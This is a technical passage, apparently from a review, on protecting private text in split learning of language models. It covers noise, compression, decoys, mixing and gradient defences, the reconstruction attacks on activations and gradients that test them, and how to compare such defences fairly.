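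The main version of the system degraded the model too much to be usable. It raised held-out cross-entropy by 0.92 nats in the original run and 0.90 in a repeat, well over the preset limit of 0.35. A rise of 0.9 nats multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. In a second version, the server took over only four layers, and cross-entropy rose by 0.05 to 0.09 nats. A simpler set of attacks on the activations had an excess of 0.4 to 0.8 points in this version, compared with 9.5 to 10.7 points without the defence.

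These drops in performance are weak evidence of how much noise and compression hurt the model. In place of Qwen's own layers, the server trains a substitute with about 100 to 161 parameters, which can work on rotated vectors. Replacing eleven pretrained layers with something so small may account for much of the 0.9 nats. In the four-layer version, three runs without the defence were worse by 0.00, 0.12 and 0.43 nats, so the drop in the defended runs is within the ordinary variation between runs. Those runs were also short, at 2,000 training steps. The client in that version keeps 24 of 28 layers, so it saves little work.

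### Which ingredient protects the text?

The Qwen3 results don't show that compression contributed to privacy. With the full defence on, the excess was 0.29 points at a width of 64 and 0.27 at 1,024. Both are so close to guessing that any benefit from the narrower width would not have been visible. A fair test would weaken the other protections until the attacker began to succeed, then compare the two widths.

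The decoys added little protection. The gradient the client returned during training showed which rows were decoys, and even an attacker who had already discarded them was only 0.5 to 0.9 points above the baseline on the main version. Rotation was not enough by itself. Politis and Pappas report that three early versions protected only by rotation leaked between 18% and 66% of tokens.

This leaves the noise and the private encoder, and the noise is probably responsible for much of the protection. In the idealised calculation, an attacker who knows every secret recovers only about 9% of tokens when σ = 0.35*C*, not far above the baseline of 5%. An attacker who does not know the encoder or the rotation should do worse. But Politis and Pappas give no recovery rates for noise alone or the encoder alone. They say only that the bottleneck leaked when used alone and that noise ruined the model before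 it was strong enough to hide the text.

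## What happens to the gradients exchanged during training?

The gradients come from the same computation as the activations, run backwards, so a defence that alters the activations also alters the gradients that train the client's layers. The gradients also leak text, and adding noise to the activations does little to prevent that.

### Training through a compressor

When the client sends a sketch *s* = *R*ᵀ*h* instead of the activation *h*, the server returns a gradient for the *k* numbers in *s*. The client converts it with the chain rule:

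$$\nabla_h L = R\,\nabla_s L$$

Cihangiroglu and colleagues use this rule in their image classifiers. The rule is exact and shrinks the returning traffic by the same factor as the outgoing traffic. But the resulting gradient is always a linear combination of the *k* columns of *R*. When the projection reduces 768 numbers to 64, the client's layers receive no training signal in the other 704 directions.

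For example, let *R* have the single column (0.6, 0.8) and let *h* = (2, 1). The client sends *s* = 2, and the server rebuilds the activation as (1.2, 1.6). If the gradient at that point is (1, −0.5), the server returns 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which the client converts to (0.12, 0.16). The gradient's length falls from 1.12 to 0.2, and its second component changes sign.

This is still the correct gradient for the compressed model, whose loss no longer depends on the discarded direction. If the client's layers are trainable, they can learn to move useful information into the directions that compression keeps. If the client freezes them, only the server's layers can adapt.

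A nonlinear compressor also limits each token's gradient to at most *k* directions, but these directions differ from token to token. Rounding is harder to train through because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Gradients are usually computed as if rounding left the activation unchanged, which makes them approximate.

### Training through noise

If the client sends *h* + *n*, where *n* is Gaussian noise of scale σ, the server computes the gradient *g* at the noisy point. A Taylor expansion gives its average:

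$$\mathbb{E}[g(h+n)] \approx g(h) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(h)$$

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation. On each step the gradient also has a random error of about *Hn*, which averages out over many steps. The σ² term doesn't average out, and it disappears only if the loss is a quadratic function of the activation, which the server's nonlinear layers prevent.

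A single ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, shows the effect. Suppose the loss is a weight *w* times the unit's output, with *w* = 1 and σ = 1. The client's gradient is then 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, and the gradient for *w* is the unit's output.

| Clean input | Client's gradient, clean | Client's gradient, noisy average | Gradient for *w*, clean | Gradient for *w*, noisy average |
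|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 | 2.01 |

The bias is large when the input is within about one σ of the point where the unit switches on, and almost vanishes further away. Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of unit in *Mask-Encoded Sparsification* to prove that compression errors that average zero can still bias the gradients in split learning.

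The noisy gradients are biased relative to the gradients of a noise-free model's loss. Their average is exactly the gradient of the average loss under noise, so a client that will also add noise at inference is training for the right objective. This may be why training with noise restored much of DistilBERT's accuracy in experiments by Maeng and colleagues.

### Does training still converge?

Zhou and colleagues also bound how far compression errors can push training off course. Let *E* be the average length of the error in an activation, *H* a bound on the server's second derivatives, and *J* a bound on the client's first derivatives. The error in the server's gradient is then at most *HE*, and in the client's at most *HJE*. After *T* steps, the average squared length of the true gradient, which would be zero at a perfect stopping point, is at most

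$$8\sqrt{\frac{\gamma L\,(v+B^2)}{T}} + 2B^2,\qquad B^2=(1+J^2)H^2E^2$$

where γ is the total fall in the loss, *L* measures how quickly the gradient can change, and *v* is the ordinary variance from training on small batches. (Zhou and colleagues print *E* without the square in *B*², but their bounds on the gradient errors imply it.) More steps shrink the first term but not the second. The second term disappears only if the compression error never pushes against the true gradient, which a client can't check in advance.

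This bound doesn't help much in choosing a defence because it depends only on the size of the error. With σ = 0.35*C* on 768 numbers, the error has length about 9.7*C*. A client that sent only zeros would have an error of at most *C*, and so a better bound, but the server would learn nothing from its text.

*Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Compression with Guarantees* (2022) removes the second term with a method called AQ-SGD, which rounds the change in each activation since the last pass over the same text instead of the activation itself. As training settles, the changes shrink, and so do the rounding errors. The method converges at the same rate as ordinary training and worked with 2 to 4 bits per number on models of 1.5 billion parameters, where rounding the activations directly failed. But it works because the server's copy of each activation becomes more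 accurate during training, which a privacy defence has to prevent.

### Training with narrow links

In pipeline parallelism, one owner spreads a model's layers over several machines, which exchange activations and gradients much as a client and server do in split learning. Recent work shows that sending less data between the machines need not ruin training. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch on four machines, reducing each activation from 1,024 numbers to 64. Cross-entropy stayed within about 0.08 nats of uncompressed training.

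Each link has its own projection, which is trained on the task loss and whose columns are made perpendicular again after every step. Gradients return through the same projection. Learned projections without this step did worse than fixed ones, and performance degraded much more as compression increased when all links shared a single fixed subspace.

A client that wants to keep its text private could not use this method, because the machines also send one another the token IDs. Each machine subtracts a token-specific vector from the activation before projecting it, and the next machine adds one back. Janson and colleagues do this because the token-specific part of an activation is spread over too many directions to compress well. After they removed it, about 250 of the 1,024 directions held 99% of what remained.

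*ResBM* (2026) puts a learned encoder and decoder at each link and keeps a narrow version of the residual path through it. Its main experiments trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on as many as 11 billion tokens. At 100-fold and 128-fold compression, ResBM reached the lowest loss of the methods compared.

The fixed projection on GPT-2 did far worse with only twelvefold compression, but it was added to an already trained model that then trained only briefly. The pipeline models had the narrow links from the start and trained on billions of tokens, so their layers could adapt to the links. A client that fine-tunes briefly on a small private collection is closer to the GPT-2 case.

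### Why a gradient points to the next token

GPT-2 scores each vocabulary token *v* by the dot product of its embedding *e*ᵥ with the final vector *z*ₜ, and turns the scores into probabilities *p*ᵥ. The derivative of the loss at position *t* is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_t} = \sum_v p_v e_v - e_{x_{t+1}}$$

which is the average embedding under the model's prediction minus the embedding of the token that really came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, that token's embedding has a weight of −0.9, while all the others share a total weight of +0.9. Reversing the gradient's sign therefore gives a vector that leans strongly towards the next token. A confident correct prediction leaves almost no gradient, but an attacker could often guess such a token anyway.

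At an earlier cut, the gradient has passed back through several layers and mixed with the losses at later positions, so it carries a weaker signal about the tokens. Politis and Pappas tested an attack on GPT-2 that used only the gradients. It recovered 50% of tokens with the cut after layer six and 24% with the cut after layer three.

### What the gradients add on GPT-2

In the matched comparison, the activation-only attacker uses the activations to list 32 candidates for each position. The joint attacker keeps the best 16 of these and adds 16 from the gradient at the previous position. Both then run the same beam search with the same number of checks.

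| Recovery (%) | Cut after layer 3, public copy | Cut after layer 3, trained copy | Cut after layer 6, public copy | Cut after layer 6, trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, activations only | 97.39 | 97.81 | 94.20 | 94.81 |
| Tokens, with gradients | 98.29 | 98.72 | 97.38 | 98.27 |
| Whole documents, activations only | 43.13 | 51.41 | 13.71 | 20.23 |
| Whole documents, with gradients | 55.51 | 66.13 | 37.77 | 58.55 |

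In the main setting, layer six with the public copy, the gradients raised token recovery by 3.17 points (95% interval 2.72 to 3.64) and made whole-document recovery 2.75 times higher. They corrected about 55% of the tokens that the activation-only attacker got wrong. This figure understates their value because they cannot help with the first token, which no earlier position predicts. Errors on that token account for more than half of the joint attacker's remaining mistakes. At the other 31 positions, the gradients removed nearly three-quarters of the errors.

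Two controls confirm that the gain came from the gradients' content. The attacker recovered 93.91% of tokens when given the gradient of a different document, and 93.89% when random tokens replaced those obtained from the gradient. Both results are slightly below the activation-only result because half of the list was wasted.

Politis and Pappas then degraded the gradients that the attacker saw, without changing the training. Gaussian noise on the same scale as a typical gradient entry left recovery at 96.83%, preserving 83% of the gain. Rounding to four bits left recovery at 96.38%, preserving 69%. Weaker noise and 8-bit rounding made almost no difference. The attacker only needs the right token to appear among 16 suggestions, and even with the stronger noise, the gradient keeps a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the true one.

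The attacker in these tests saw one gradient per passage, computed on the finished model. An observer during real training sees a new gradient for the same passage on every pass through the data and could combine them.

The size of a gradient can also leak information about the text. In their experiment with 4-bit rounding, clipping and noisy gradients, Politis and Pappas used the total gradient length for each document to guess whether it contained each of three chosen tokens. They scored each guess from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect separation) and reported the best of the three. This best score averaged between 0.16 and 0.27, though the tokens themselves could not be recovered. Chance alone would give about 0.1 if each token appeared in half of the documents, so any leak was weak.

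### Decoys that gave themselves away

The two-node Qwen3 system, which uses 48 decoys and a secret rotation, passed a test on its activations but leaked through its gradients. The client computes the loss on the server's output and sends back a gradient for each row of that output.

The loss does not depend on the decoys, so their gradients were exactly zero. Rotating or rescaling a vector of zeros leaves it unchanged, and shuffling only moves it along with its row. The server could therefore find the real rows by looking for nonzero gradients. This worked on all 4,096 frames (batches of 80 rows) in each of nine training runs, with no attack model or known text. The original evaluation did not reveal this leak because it tested only the activations.

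Telling real rows from decoys reveals much less than recovering their tokens would. In the main version of the system, Politis and Pappas trained a classifier on the gradients, and it recovered 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points more tokens than guessing. The same kind of classifier did nearly as well on the activations once it knew which rows were real, so the gradients helped mainly by revealing which rows were real. The gradient classifier's gain came from common tokens, and it recovered no rare ones.

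The test was repeated on the version with four server layers, which loses much less quality. All six runs, on two sets of Wikipedia text, passed both the quality check and the privacy check on the activations. When the attacker used activations and gradients together, the upper confidence limit on the attack's success was above the allowed one point over guessing in all six runs.

The fix was to clip each row's gradient to a length of 0.01 and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0035 to every number, including those in the decoy rows. The table compares the same three seeds with and without this fix.

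| Seed | Cross-entropy cost, open gradient (nats) | Cross-entropy cost, repaired (nats) | Excess recovery, open gradient (points) | Excess recovery, repaired (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 1.95 | 0.48 |
| 52 | 0.063 | 0.078 | 2.18 | 0.48 |
| 53 | 0.071 | 0.083 | 1.77 | 0.48 |

The repair raised the loss by about 0.01 nats and brought the attack back to the level of guessing. Without any of the system's defences, the same attack scored 34 points above guessing, so it could detect a large leak.

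After the repair, looking for zeros did not identify the real rows in any of 1,024 frames. It agreed with the truth on 40% of rows, the same score as calling every row real, since 32 of 80 are. Length could still help distinguish the rows. The noise has a length of about 0.028 over 64 numbers, and adding a real gradient of length 0.01 makes the total slightly longer. If every real gradient reached the clipping limit, a real row would be longer than a decoy about two times in three, which is better than chance but far weaker than exact identification.

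Politis and Pappas list five kinds of attack that they did not measure:

- combining observations from many training steps;
- using the state that the server keeps between steps;
- using the timing of messages;
- testing whether a text was in the training set, or what properties it had;
- recovering text from the server's replies.

They also did not adapt the published methods for reconstructing whole sequences from gradients, or run attacks in which the server alters its messages. The repaired runs lasted 2,000 steps on one of the two text datasets.

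### Mixing rows and correcting the gradient

Secret mixup avoids the zeros by blending each real activation with a decoy, instead of sending the two separately. In the version that Politis and Pappas tested on GPT-2, the true activation had a weight λ of 0.75. The server returns a gradient *g* for the blend, and the client runs the decoy alone to get *g*_decoy. It then computes

$$g_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{g-(1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{decoy}}}{\lambda}$$

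This is exact if the server's layers are linear, and otherwise approximate. Dividing by 0.75 also makes any error in *g* a third larger. The method raised perplexity by 27% to 32%, which is an increase in loss of about a quarter of a nat. The attacker rebuilt at most 1.48% of documents exactly but recovered 83% to 91% of tokens from the activations. These attacks did not use the gradients, so an attacker who did might recover more.

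### Protecting the gradient directly

*The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested DP-Forward's noise on Qwen3-1.7B with the two-cut arrangement, using a set of school maths problems. The noise lowered the ROUGE-L score of an attack on the activations from 0.76 to 0.57. A gradient-matching attack, which searches for the text whose gradient best fits the observed one, scored 0.74 with or without the noise.

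Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Mirage*, study this attack at the second cut, where the client sends the server a gradient computed from its private labels. The attacker already has the server's output activations, so it only has to search for the labels. Their defence changes the gradient in three ways:

- The client computes two losses. The full loss trains its own last layers, and a loss over about 60% of the tokens produces the gradient that it sends. The selection changes between passes, so that every token contributes eventually.
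- It multiplies each token's loss by a random factor between 1,500 and 2,000. When the gradient for its first layers comes back, it divides by the average factor of 1,750.
- It replaces the gradient's direction with a random one drawn around it, and keeps the length.

The table gives results for models fine-tuned on code instructions. The client kept the first six layers and the last five. "No gradient sent" means the client trained only its own last layers.

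| Defence | Llama-3-8B, ROUGE-L | Llama-3-8B, perplexity | DeepSeek-7B, ROUGE-L | DeepSeek-7B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.44 | 1.00 | 4.38 |
| Pruning (small entries set to zero) | 1.00 | 5.29 | 0.99 | 5.39 |
| Gaussian noise, ε = 10,240 | 0.56 | 4.67 | 0.74 | 5.00 |
| Gradient Mirage | 0.20 | 4.45 | 0.07 | 5.30 |
| No gradient sent | – | 4.83 | – | 5.44 |

On Llama-3, Gradient Mirage kept nearly all the benefit of training the server's layers and stopped most of the attack. On DeepSeek, it kept only about an eighth of that benefit, measured in nats, so a client could have done almost as well by sending no gradient. Gaussian noise with a much smaller ε also stopped the attack on Llama-3, but it made training unstable, and the result was worse than if the client had sent no gradient.

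The random direction has a formal metric privacy guarantee, with a budget of 512 per radian. For two gradients at right angles, this allows the odds to change by a factor of *e* to the power 804, so in practice the protection has to come from the amount of noise. If the client treats each token's 4,096 numbers separately, a budget of 512 leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with the true direction. To reach the same similarity, Gaussian noise would need to be about eight times the size of the gradient's typical entry, far more than in the GPT-2 tests where noise barely helped.

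Miao and colleagues also tested an attack that estimates the unknown scale while searching for the labels, and it scored 0.21 instead of 0.20. Their attacks use one training step at a time, but a server that recognised the same passage on later passes could combine steps with different selections of tokens. Keeping the gradient's length would not help against a leak like the one in the Qwen3 system, because a gradient of zero has no direction to randomise. The defence also does not protect the activations, from which the server can read most of the same text.

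MIXGUARD, the defence of Chen, Gao and colleagues, covers both directions. The client blends the activations of a private text with those of several other texts, using secret weights. It sends only the blends and recombines the server's outputs. Because the server's layers are nonlinear, the result is only approximate, so a small calibration model on the client corrects it. The client then adds Gaussian noise to the gradient it sends, with

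$$\sigma = \gamma\,\lVert \text{calibration residual}\rVert^2$$

where γ sets the overall strength. The idea is that a text unlike the public data used for calibration will have a larger residual, and probably contains more private detail. The published formula measures the residual against the server's true output, which the client could get only by sending the unblended activation. The algorithm uses the size of the calibration model's correction instead, which the client can compute itself.

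On the maths problems, a gradient-matching attack scored 0.74 without a defence. With MIXGUARD, it scored 0.39 without gradient noise, 0.37 with noise of a fixed size, and 0.30 with adaptive noise. Most of the protection therefore came from the blending and the secret tokens that MIXGUARD inserts into the text. The effect of the noise on quality is unclear. The model solved 45.5% of problems with adaptive noise and only 30.9% without it, though less noise should not make a model worse. With both the noise and the secret tokens removed, it solved 47.9%. These erratic differences suggest that training varied a good deal between runs, so the 0.09 drop in the attack score with adaptive noise may not be reliable either.

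## How can noise and compression be compared so that the result can be trusted?

A fair experiment tests noise and compression on the same model, cut and text, each against an attacker who knows the defence, and compares leakage at settings that reduce utility by the same amount. Most experiments so far skip at least one of these steps.

### The steps of a fair comparison

1. Fix the model, its starting weights, the cut, the training text and the held-out text. Fix what the attacker has as well, including the copy of the client's layers, the number of public passages, and the number of candidates or optimisation steps per token.
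2. Run every attack on the undefended model.
3. Sweep the settings. For noise, raise σ/*C* in small steps until recovery reaches the guessing baseline. For compression, lower the width *k* in small steps. To test the two together, run a grid of both. Fine-tune the model afresh at each setting, with at least three random seeds.
4. Attack every setting with a candidate search by an attacker who knows σ and the compression map. Run other attacks too, and keep the highest score.
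5. Measure the utility cost of each setting on the same held-out text, relative to an undefended model trained with the same seed.
6. Plot recovery against cost, with one curve per defence, and compare the curves at equal cost.

Testing four noise levels, four widths and all 16 combinations of the two gives 24 settings. Adding the undefended model and running each of the 25 with three seeds gives 75 fine-tuned models. This is practical on GPT-2, since Politis and Pappas trained 200 models for their rounding experiment alone.

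Politis and Pappas propose a similar approach in *LLM-Attack Suite*. They record eight items for each test: the defended model, the attacker's position, the messages seen, the attacker's knowledge, the budget, the text, the measure of success, and the controls with the pass rule. Two results are comparable if they differ only in the item under study. The suite also saves the messages so that later attacks can run on them.

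The numbers in the next table are invented to illustrate the comparison and are not evidence for either defence. The "standard" attack ignores the defence, and the "adapted" attack takes it into account.

| Defence (invented data) | Cost (nats) | Recovery, standard attack (%) | Recovery, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Noise, σ = 0.05*C* | 0.05 | 93 | 94 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1*C* | 0.15 | 80 | 88 |
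| Noise, σ = 0.2*C* | 0.50 | 41 | 60 |
| Noise, σ = 0.4*C* | 1.60 | 6 | 15 |
| Compressor, *k* = 512 | 0.02 | 60 | 94 |
| Compressor, *k* = 256 | 0.10 | 25 | 93 |
| Compressor, *k* = 128 | 0.30 | 6 | 90 |
| Compressor, *k* = 64 | 0.90 | 3 | 82 |

When each defence raises the model's loss by 0.30 nats, noise leaks less than compression. Compression leaks 90%, while noise leaks an estimated 76%, based on a straight line between its rows at 0.15 and 0.50 nats. Comparing noise at 0.1*C* with the 64-number compressor would favour the compressor, which leaks 82% against 88% for noise but raises the loss six times as much. Under the standard attack, the order at 0.30 nats reverses, with 63% for noise and 6% for compression.

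Each defence also needs the same amount of tuning. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) examined defences against membership inference, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Many evaluations used weak attacks or did not adapt them to the defence. They also compared new defences with poorly performing versions of DP-SGD, which made the new defences look better. The equivalent mistake in split learning is to compare a trained compressor with noise that the model was not trained with. Tuning can matter more than the choice of defence, as the soft prompt did in the DEL system.

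### Attacks that fail without a defence

If an attack recovers nothing from an undefended model, any defence will look perfect against it. For example, *VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked an attack that optimises a continuous variable for each token until the client's layers reproduce the activations. On programming tasks with CodeLlama-7B, the attack recovered only about 5% of the text even without a defence.

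A control that succeeds in one setting does not show that the attack works in another. In their Qwen3 system, Politis and Pappas trained a transformer attacker that scored 24 points above guessing on undefended activations. On a different set of undefended recordings, the same kind of attacker scored only 0.66 points above guessing, compared with 0.50 for a copy trained on shuffled labels, which give it nothing real to learn. A low score for a defence tested on those recordings would therefore not have shown that the defence worked.

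A control shows that an attack can detect a large leak, but not how small a leak it can detect. To find out, Politis and Pappas planted a known token signal in a growing share of the data and measured how much more the attacker recovered than it would have by guessing.

| Share of data with the planted leak | All tokens, excess (points) | Rare tokens, excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.35 | 0.08 |
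| 4% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 6% | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 4.19 | 1.97 |
| 30% | 22.51 | 14.18 |
| 100% | 94.88 | 100.00 |

Their rule fails a defence when the upper confidence limit of the excess is above one point, and the planted leak first caused a failure when it covered 6% of the data. A pass therefore cannot rule out a leak in 4% of the data. The attacker's cross-entropy was even less sensitive and barely changed when 10% of the data leaked. This calibration came from a single run, so the 6% threshold is approximate.

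Too little test data causes the opposite error, rejecting a defence that works. Because the rule uses an upper confidence limit, even an attacker who does no better than guessing has a positive excess. Politis and Pappas calculate that this minimum excess was 2.3 to 3.9 points in the tests on different kinds of text, which scored 768 tokens, so no defence could have passed. By their formula, a test with a 5% guessing baseline needs about 3,650 tokens before a defence can pass when the attacker learns nothing.

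The attacker also has to see every message the real server would see. The decoys in the Qwen3 system passed a test on the activations because that test left out the gradients.

### Scoring the wrong token

A one-position error in the code can turn a reconstruction test into a prediction test. Politis and Pappas found this error in an earlier experiment of their own, from which they had concluded that a trained cut resisted reconstruction. The activations covered tokens 1 to *T* − 1, but the labels were tokens 2 to *T*. If the text was "the patient recovered", the code took the activation for "patient" and checked whether the attacker had answered "recovered".

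Because the labels were shifted, the scores measured how well the attacker could predict the next token instead of how well it could reconstruct the input. Attacking undefended activations as a control might not reveal the mistake, because they also help predict the next token and so still give a score well above guessing. A better check is to attack the clean token embeddings, where choosing the nearest vocabulary entry should recover nearly every token. With shifted labels, that score would fall sharply.

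### Estimates of mutual information

Some researchers report an estimate of the mutual information between the text and the message. A common method, MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), trains a network called a critic, *T*, to tell real pairs of text *X* and message *Z* from pairs matched at random. The estimate is

$$L_T = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}[T(X,Z)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\left[e^{T(X,Z)}\right] \le I(X;Z)$$

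The inequality holds for every critic, so the estimate can show that at least a certain amount leaks but can never show that little leaks. Suppose the client sends one of 256 equally likely symbols in plain text. All the information leaks, which is ln 256 = 5.55 nats, or 8 bits, but a critic that always outputs zero gives an estimate of 0 − ln 1 = 0. Politis and Pappas use this example to explain why near-zero estimates in their own programme do not certify privacy. Adding another estimator does not help if it also gives a lower bound.

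Large leaks are also hard to measure as mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a high-confidence lower bound that holds for any distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. At GPT-2's cross-entropy of 3.58 nats per token, a 32-token passage carries about 115 nats, and no practical number of samples could confirm a leak that large. Token recovery avoids this problem because it counts correct guesses.

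Researchers who train with an upper bound on the leak, as in the mutual-information defence, should publish the bound's final value along with the attack scores.

### Scores that disagree

Under secret mixup, the attacker rebuilt at most 1.48% of documents exactly but recovered 83% to 91% of tokens, so the defence looks excellent on the first measure and poor on the second. Politis and Pappas found that the attacker rebuilt only 0.04% of documents with the public copy, the cut after layer six and 32 candidates per position.

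One wrong token is enough to spoil a document, but a reader with 83% of the words can still understand most of the passage.

It also matters which words the attacker recovers. Politis and Pappas counted how often the attacker recovered marked names and numbers exactly. Under secret mixup, the attacker recovered 48% to 66% of names, compared with 67% to 97% without a defence, but still recovered 94% to 96.5% of numbers. That is little protection for a medical record with dates and doses. The attacks did not account for the mixing, so an adapted attacker could recover more.

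Whole-document recovery can also change when a defence does nothing to hide the activations. Under replica median, a method meant to guard against tampering, the server runs three copies of its layers and takes the median of their outputs. The client still sends its activations unaltered. Token recovery stayed within two-thirds of a percentage point of the undefended result, but in one setting whole-document recovery fell from 43.77% to 36.11%, probably because separate training left the client's layers slightly different. A drop of seven or eight points in whole-document recovery is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

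Measures of utility can conflict in the same way. In the experiment with the shifted labels, Politis and Pappas found that a split model's held-out loss was 0.034 nats higher, which was within their limit and raises perplexity by about 3.5%. But when they gave the model the correct text up to each answer token, its most probable next token was right 18.15% of the time, down from 34.79%.

An average loss can hide such a drop when answers make up a small part of the text. If one token in a hundred belonged to an answer, a 3.4-nat rise in loss on those tokens alone would raise the average by 0.034 nats. The result comes from a single trained model, so it shows that the two measures can diverge but not how often they do. A client that wants correct answers should measure answer accuracy directly.

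### Whether the server's layers help

Utility loss measures how much worse a defended model performs than an undefended one, but a client also needs to know whether the server is worth using at all. Training a model on the client alone, with nothing coming back from the server, tests this. Politis and Pappas ran this zero-return control on six combinations of text and random seed, and the client-only model did better than the split model every time, so any privacy risk in that system came with no gain in performance.

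The client-only control has to be trained without the server from the start. Switching off the server's output in a finished split model doesn't test the same thing. The client's layers have learned to rely on that output, so the model will get worse even if a client-only model could have done just as well.

### Two searches with no acceptable setting

Politis and Pappas also report two searches for a defence that would protect the text, keep the model's quality and make real use of the server. Neither found a configuration that did all three. Both searches were exploratory and came from one group, which reused code and text from its earlier work.

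The larger one tested 19 configurations with four seeds each, in 232 training runs. The mean rise in cross-entropy had to be at most 0.10 nats, with the upper end of its 95% interval at most 0.12, and the server's layers had to improve the model. For privacy, the plan required 24 probes, which are small models trained to read something private from the messages. They covered three kinds of target, four kinds of message and two families of defence. A probe counted only if it detected a known leak and scored near zero on a control without one.

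Only four of the 24 probes met these conditions, but they were enough to find a privacy breach in 13 configurations. Five failed on utility and seven on learning gain, with some overlap.

| Reason for rejection | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | 10 |
| Privacy and learning gain | 3 |
| Utility and learning gain | 3 |
| Utility only | 2 |
| Learning gain only | 1 |

The most common outcome was a configuration that kept the model useful and benefited from the server but leaked. The six configurations without a confirmed breach all failed on utility or learning gain, so repairing the 20 broken probes could not have made any configuration pass. But all four working probes recovered bytes of the input from the gradients, so the search does not reliably show whether the activations leak.

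One configuration passed the utility test with a mean rise in cross-entropy of 0.09997 nats, just under the limit of 0.10. Its interval ran from about 0.080 to 0.120, so the true rise could easily be above the limit. The configuration failed on privacy and learning gain. Politis and Pappas drafted a follow-up with eight seeds per candidate but never ran it, after calculating that it had at most a 26% chance of confirming its candidates.

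The smaller search was the seven-defence pilot of rounding and noise, with 66 runs and three seeds per configuration. All seven defences passed on learning gain, but two, which rounded activations to one or two bits, failed on utility. The privacy limit was an advantage of 0.02 over a control. A probe that estimated how much punctuation a passage contained beat its control by 0.79 to 0.89 in correlation. The advantage of the classifier that predicts the type of the next character was about five times the limit under every defence.

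Politis and Pappas recorded four of the seven as privacy failures and three as undetermined. The undetermined label is milder than the evidence warrants. They used it because the punctuation probe's control fell slightly outside its allowed range in some runs, but the next-character probe passed its checks and detected a leak in all 21 runs.

The next-character test may be too strict for a language model, though. The server has to predict the next token, so a useful activation will usually reveal something about the next character. A two-point limit could therefore reject any defence that leaves the model working. Neither probe measures how many tokens an attacker can reconstruct, so the pilot does not show how noise and rounding would compare on token recovery.

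### The VFLAIR-LLM benchmark

In VFLAIR-LLM, Gu, Fan and colleagues tested nine defences, far more than the two searches covered, on models from BERT to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and CodeLlama. They tested the defences against three attacks that reconstruct the input and two that infer the labels from gradients. Each experiment used five seeds, and the client kept the first two or three layers. The attacker knew the weights of every layer.

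They combine privacy and utility into a defence capability score:

$$\mathrm{DCS} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{(1-\beta)(AP-AP^*)^2+\beta(MP-MP^*)^2}}$$

*AP* is the attack's success, *MP* is the model's performance on its task, and the starred values are those of an ideal defence. With β = 0.5, *AP*'s and *MP*'s distances from their ideal values count equally. A perfect defence scores 1. The published scores are consistent with an ideal attack success of zero, which makes no allowance for what an attacker could get by guessing.

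Suppose an undefended sentiment classifier has an accuracy of 0.92 and the attacker recovers 80% of the text, which gives a score of 0.64. A defence that cuts recovery to 10% without changing the accuracy scores 0.93. But a defence that cuts recovery to zero and reduces the classifier to random guessing scores 0.77, which is still higher than the undefended model's score.

The problem is worse on tasks where the model scores low even without a defence. GPT-2 scored only about 0.14 on the Alpaca instructions, so a defence that made the model useless could lower performance by no more than that and would still score 0.91. A single number of this kind can rank a useless model highly, so the plots of attack success against performance that Gu, Fan and colleagues also publish are more informative.

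The next table gives the ranges of their scores with BERT on SST-2 and on CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The client defended both the activations and the gradients. The combined score is the average of the results for the reconstruction and label attacks.

| Defence | SST-2, reconstruction | SST-2, combined | CoLA, reconstruction | CoLA, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
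| Mutual-information defence | 0.906–0.935 | 0.823–0.851 | 0.938–0.946 | 0.814–0.827 |
| Adversarial training | 0.887–0.892 | 0.808–0.815 | 0.881–0.889 | 0.785–0.794 |
| Laplace noise | 0.616–0.855 | 0.651–0.788 | 0.643–0.813 | 0.655–0.750 |
| Sparsification | 0.661–0.691 | 0.685–0.704 | 0.704–0.716 | 0.695–0.705 |

All six settings of the mutual-information defence ranked at the top on both tasks, and adversarial training took the next five places. The two strongest noise settings came next, followed by a mixture of sparsification (setting the smallest 95% to 98% of the numbers to zero) and weaker noise. On SST-2, the coin-toss classifier in the example above would have beaten every sparsification setting on the reconstruction score.

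On text generation, the learned defences also did better than noise and sparsification applied only at inference. Noise and sparsification reduced performance less when they were present during training, which is a good reason to fine-tune the model at every setting in a comparison. They also had a better trade-off between privacy and performance when the client kept five layers instead of two. The learned defences changed less, so a ranking at one cut may not hold at another.

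The lead of the mutual-information defence is less secure than it looks. Its reconstruction score on SST-2 stayed between 0.906 and 0.935, without rising steadily, as the penalty weight increased 50,000-fold from 0.00001 to 0.5. If the penalty were removing information, such a large increase should change the score more. The reconstruction attacks, as Gu, Fan and colleagues describe them, have no step for the extra networks that the defence inserts, which would make them fail at any penalty weight. The attacks in *From Prompts to Responses* had the same weakness.

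Noise may also be better than its rank suggests. Its reconstruction score on SST-2 rose from 0.667 at ε = 100 to 0.783 at 70 and 0.855 at 50, the strongest noise tested, and its scores on CoLA rose similarly. The best setting may be a smaller ε that the benchmark did not include.
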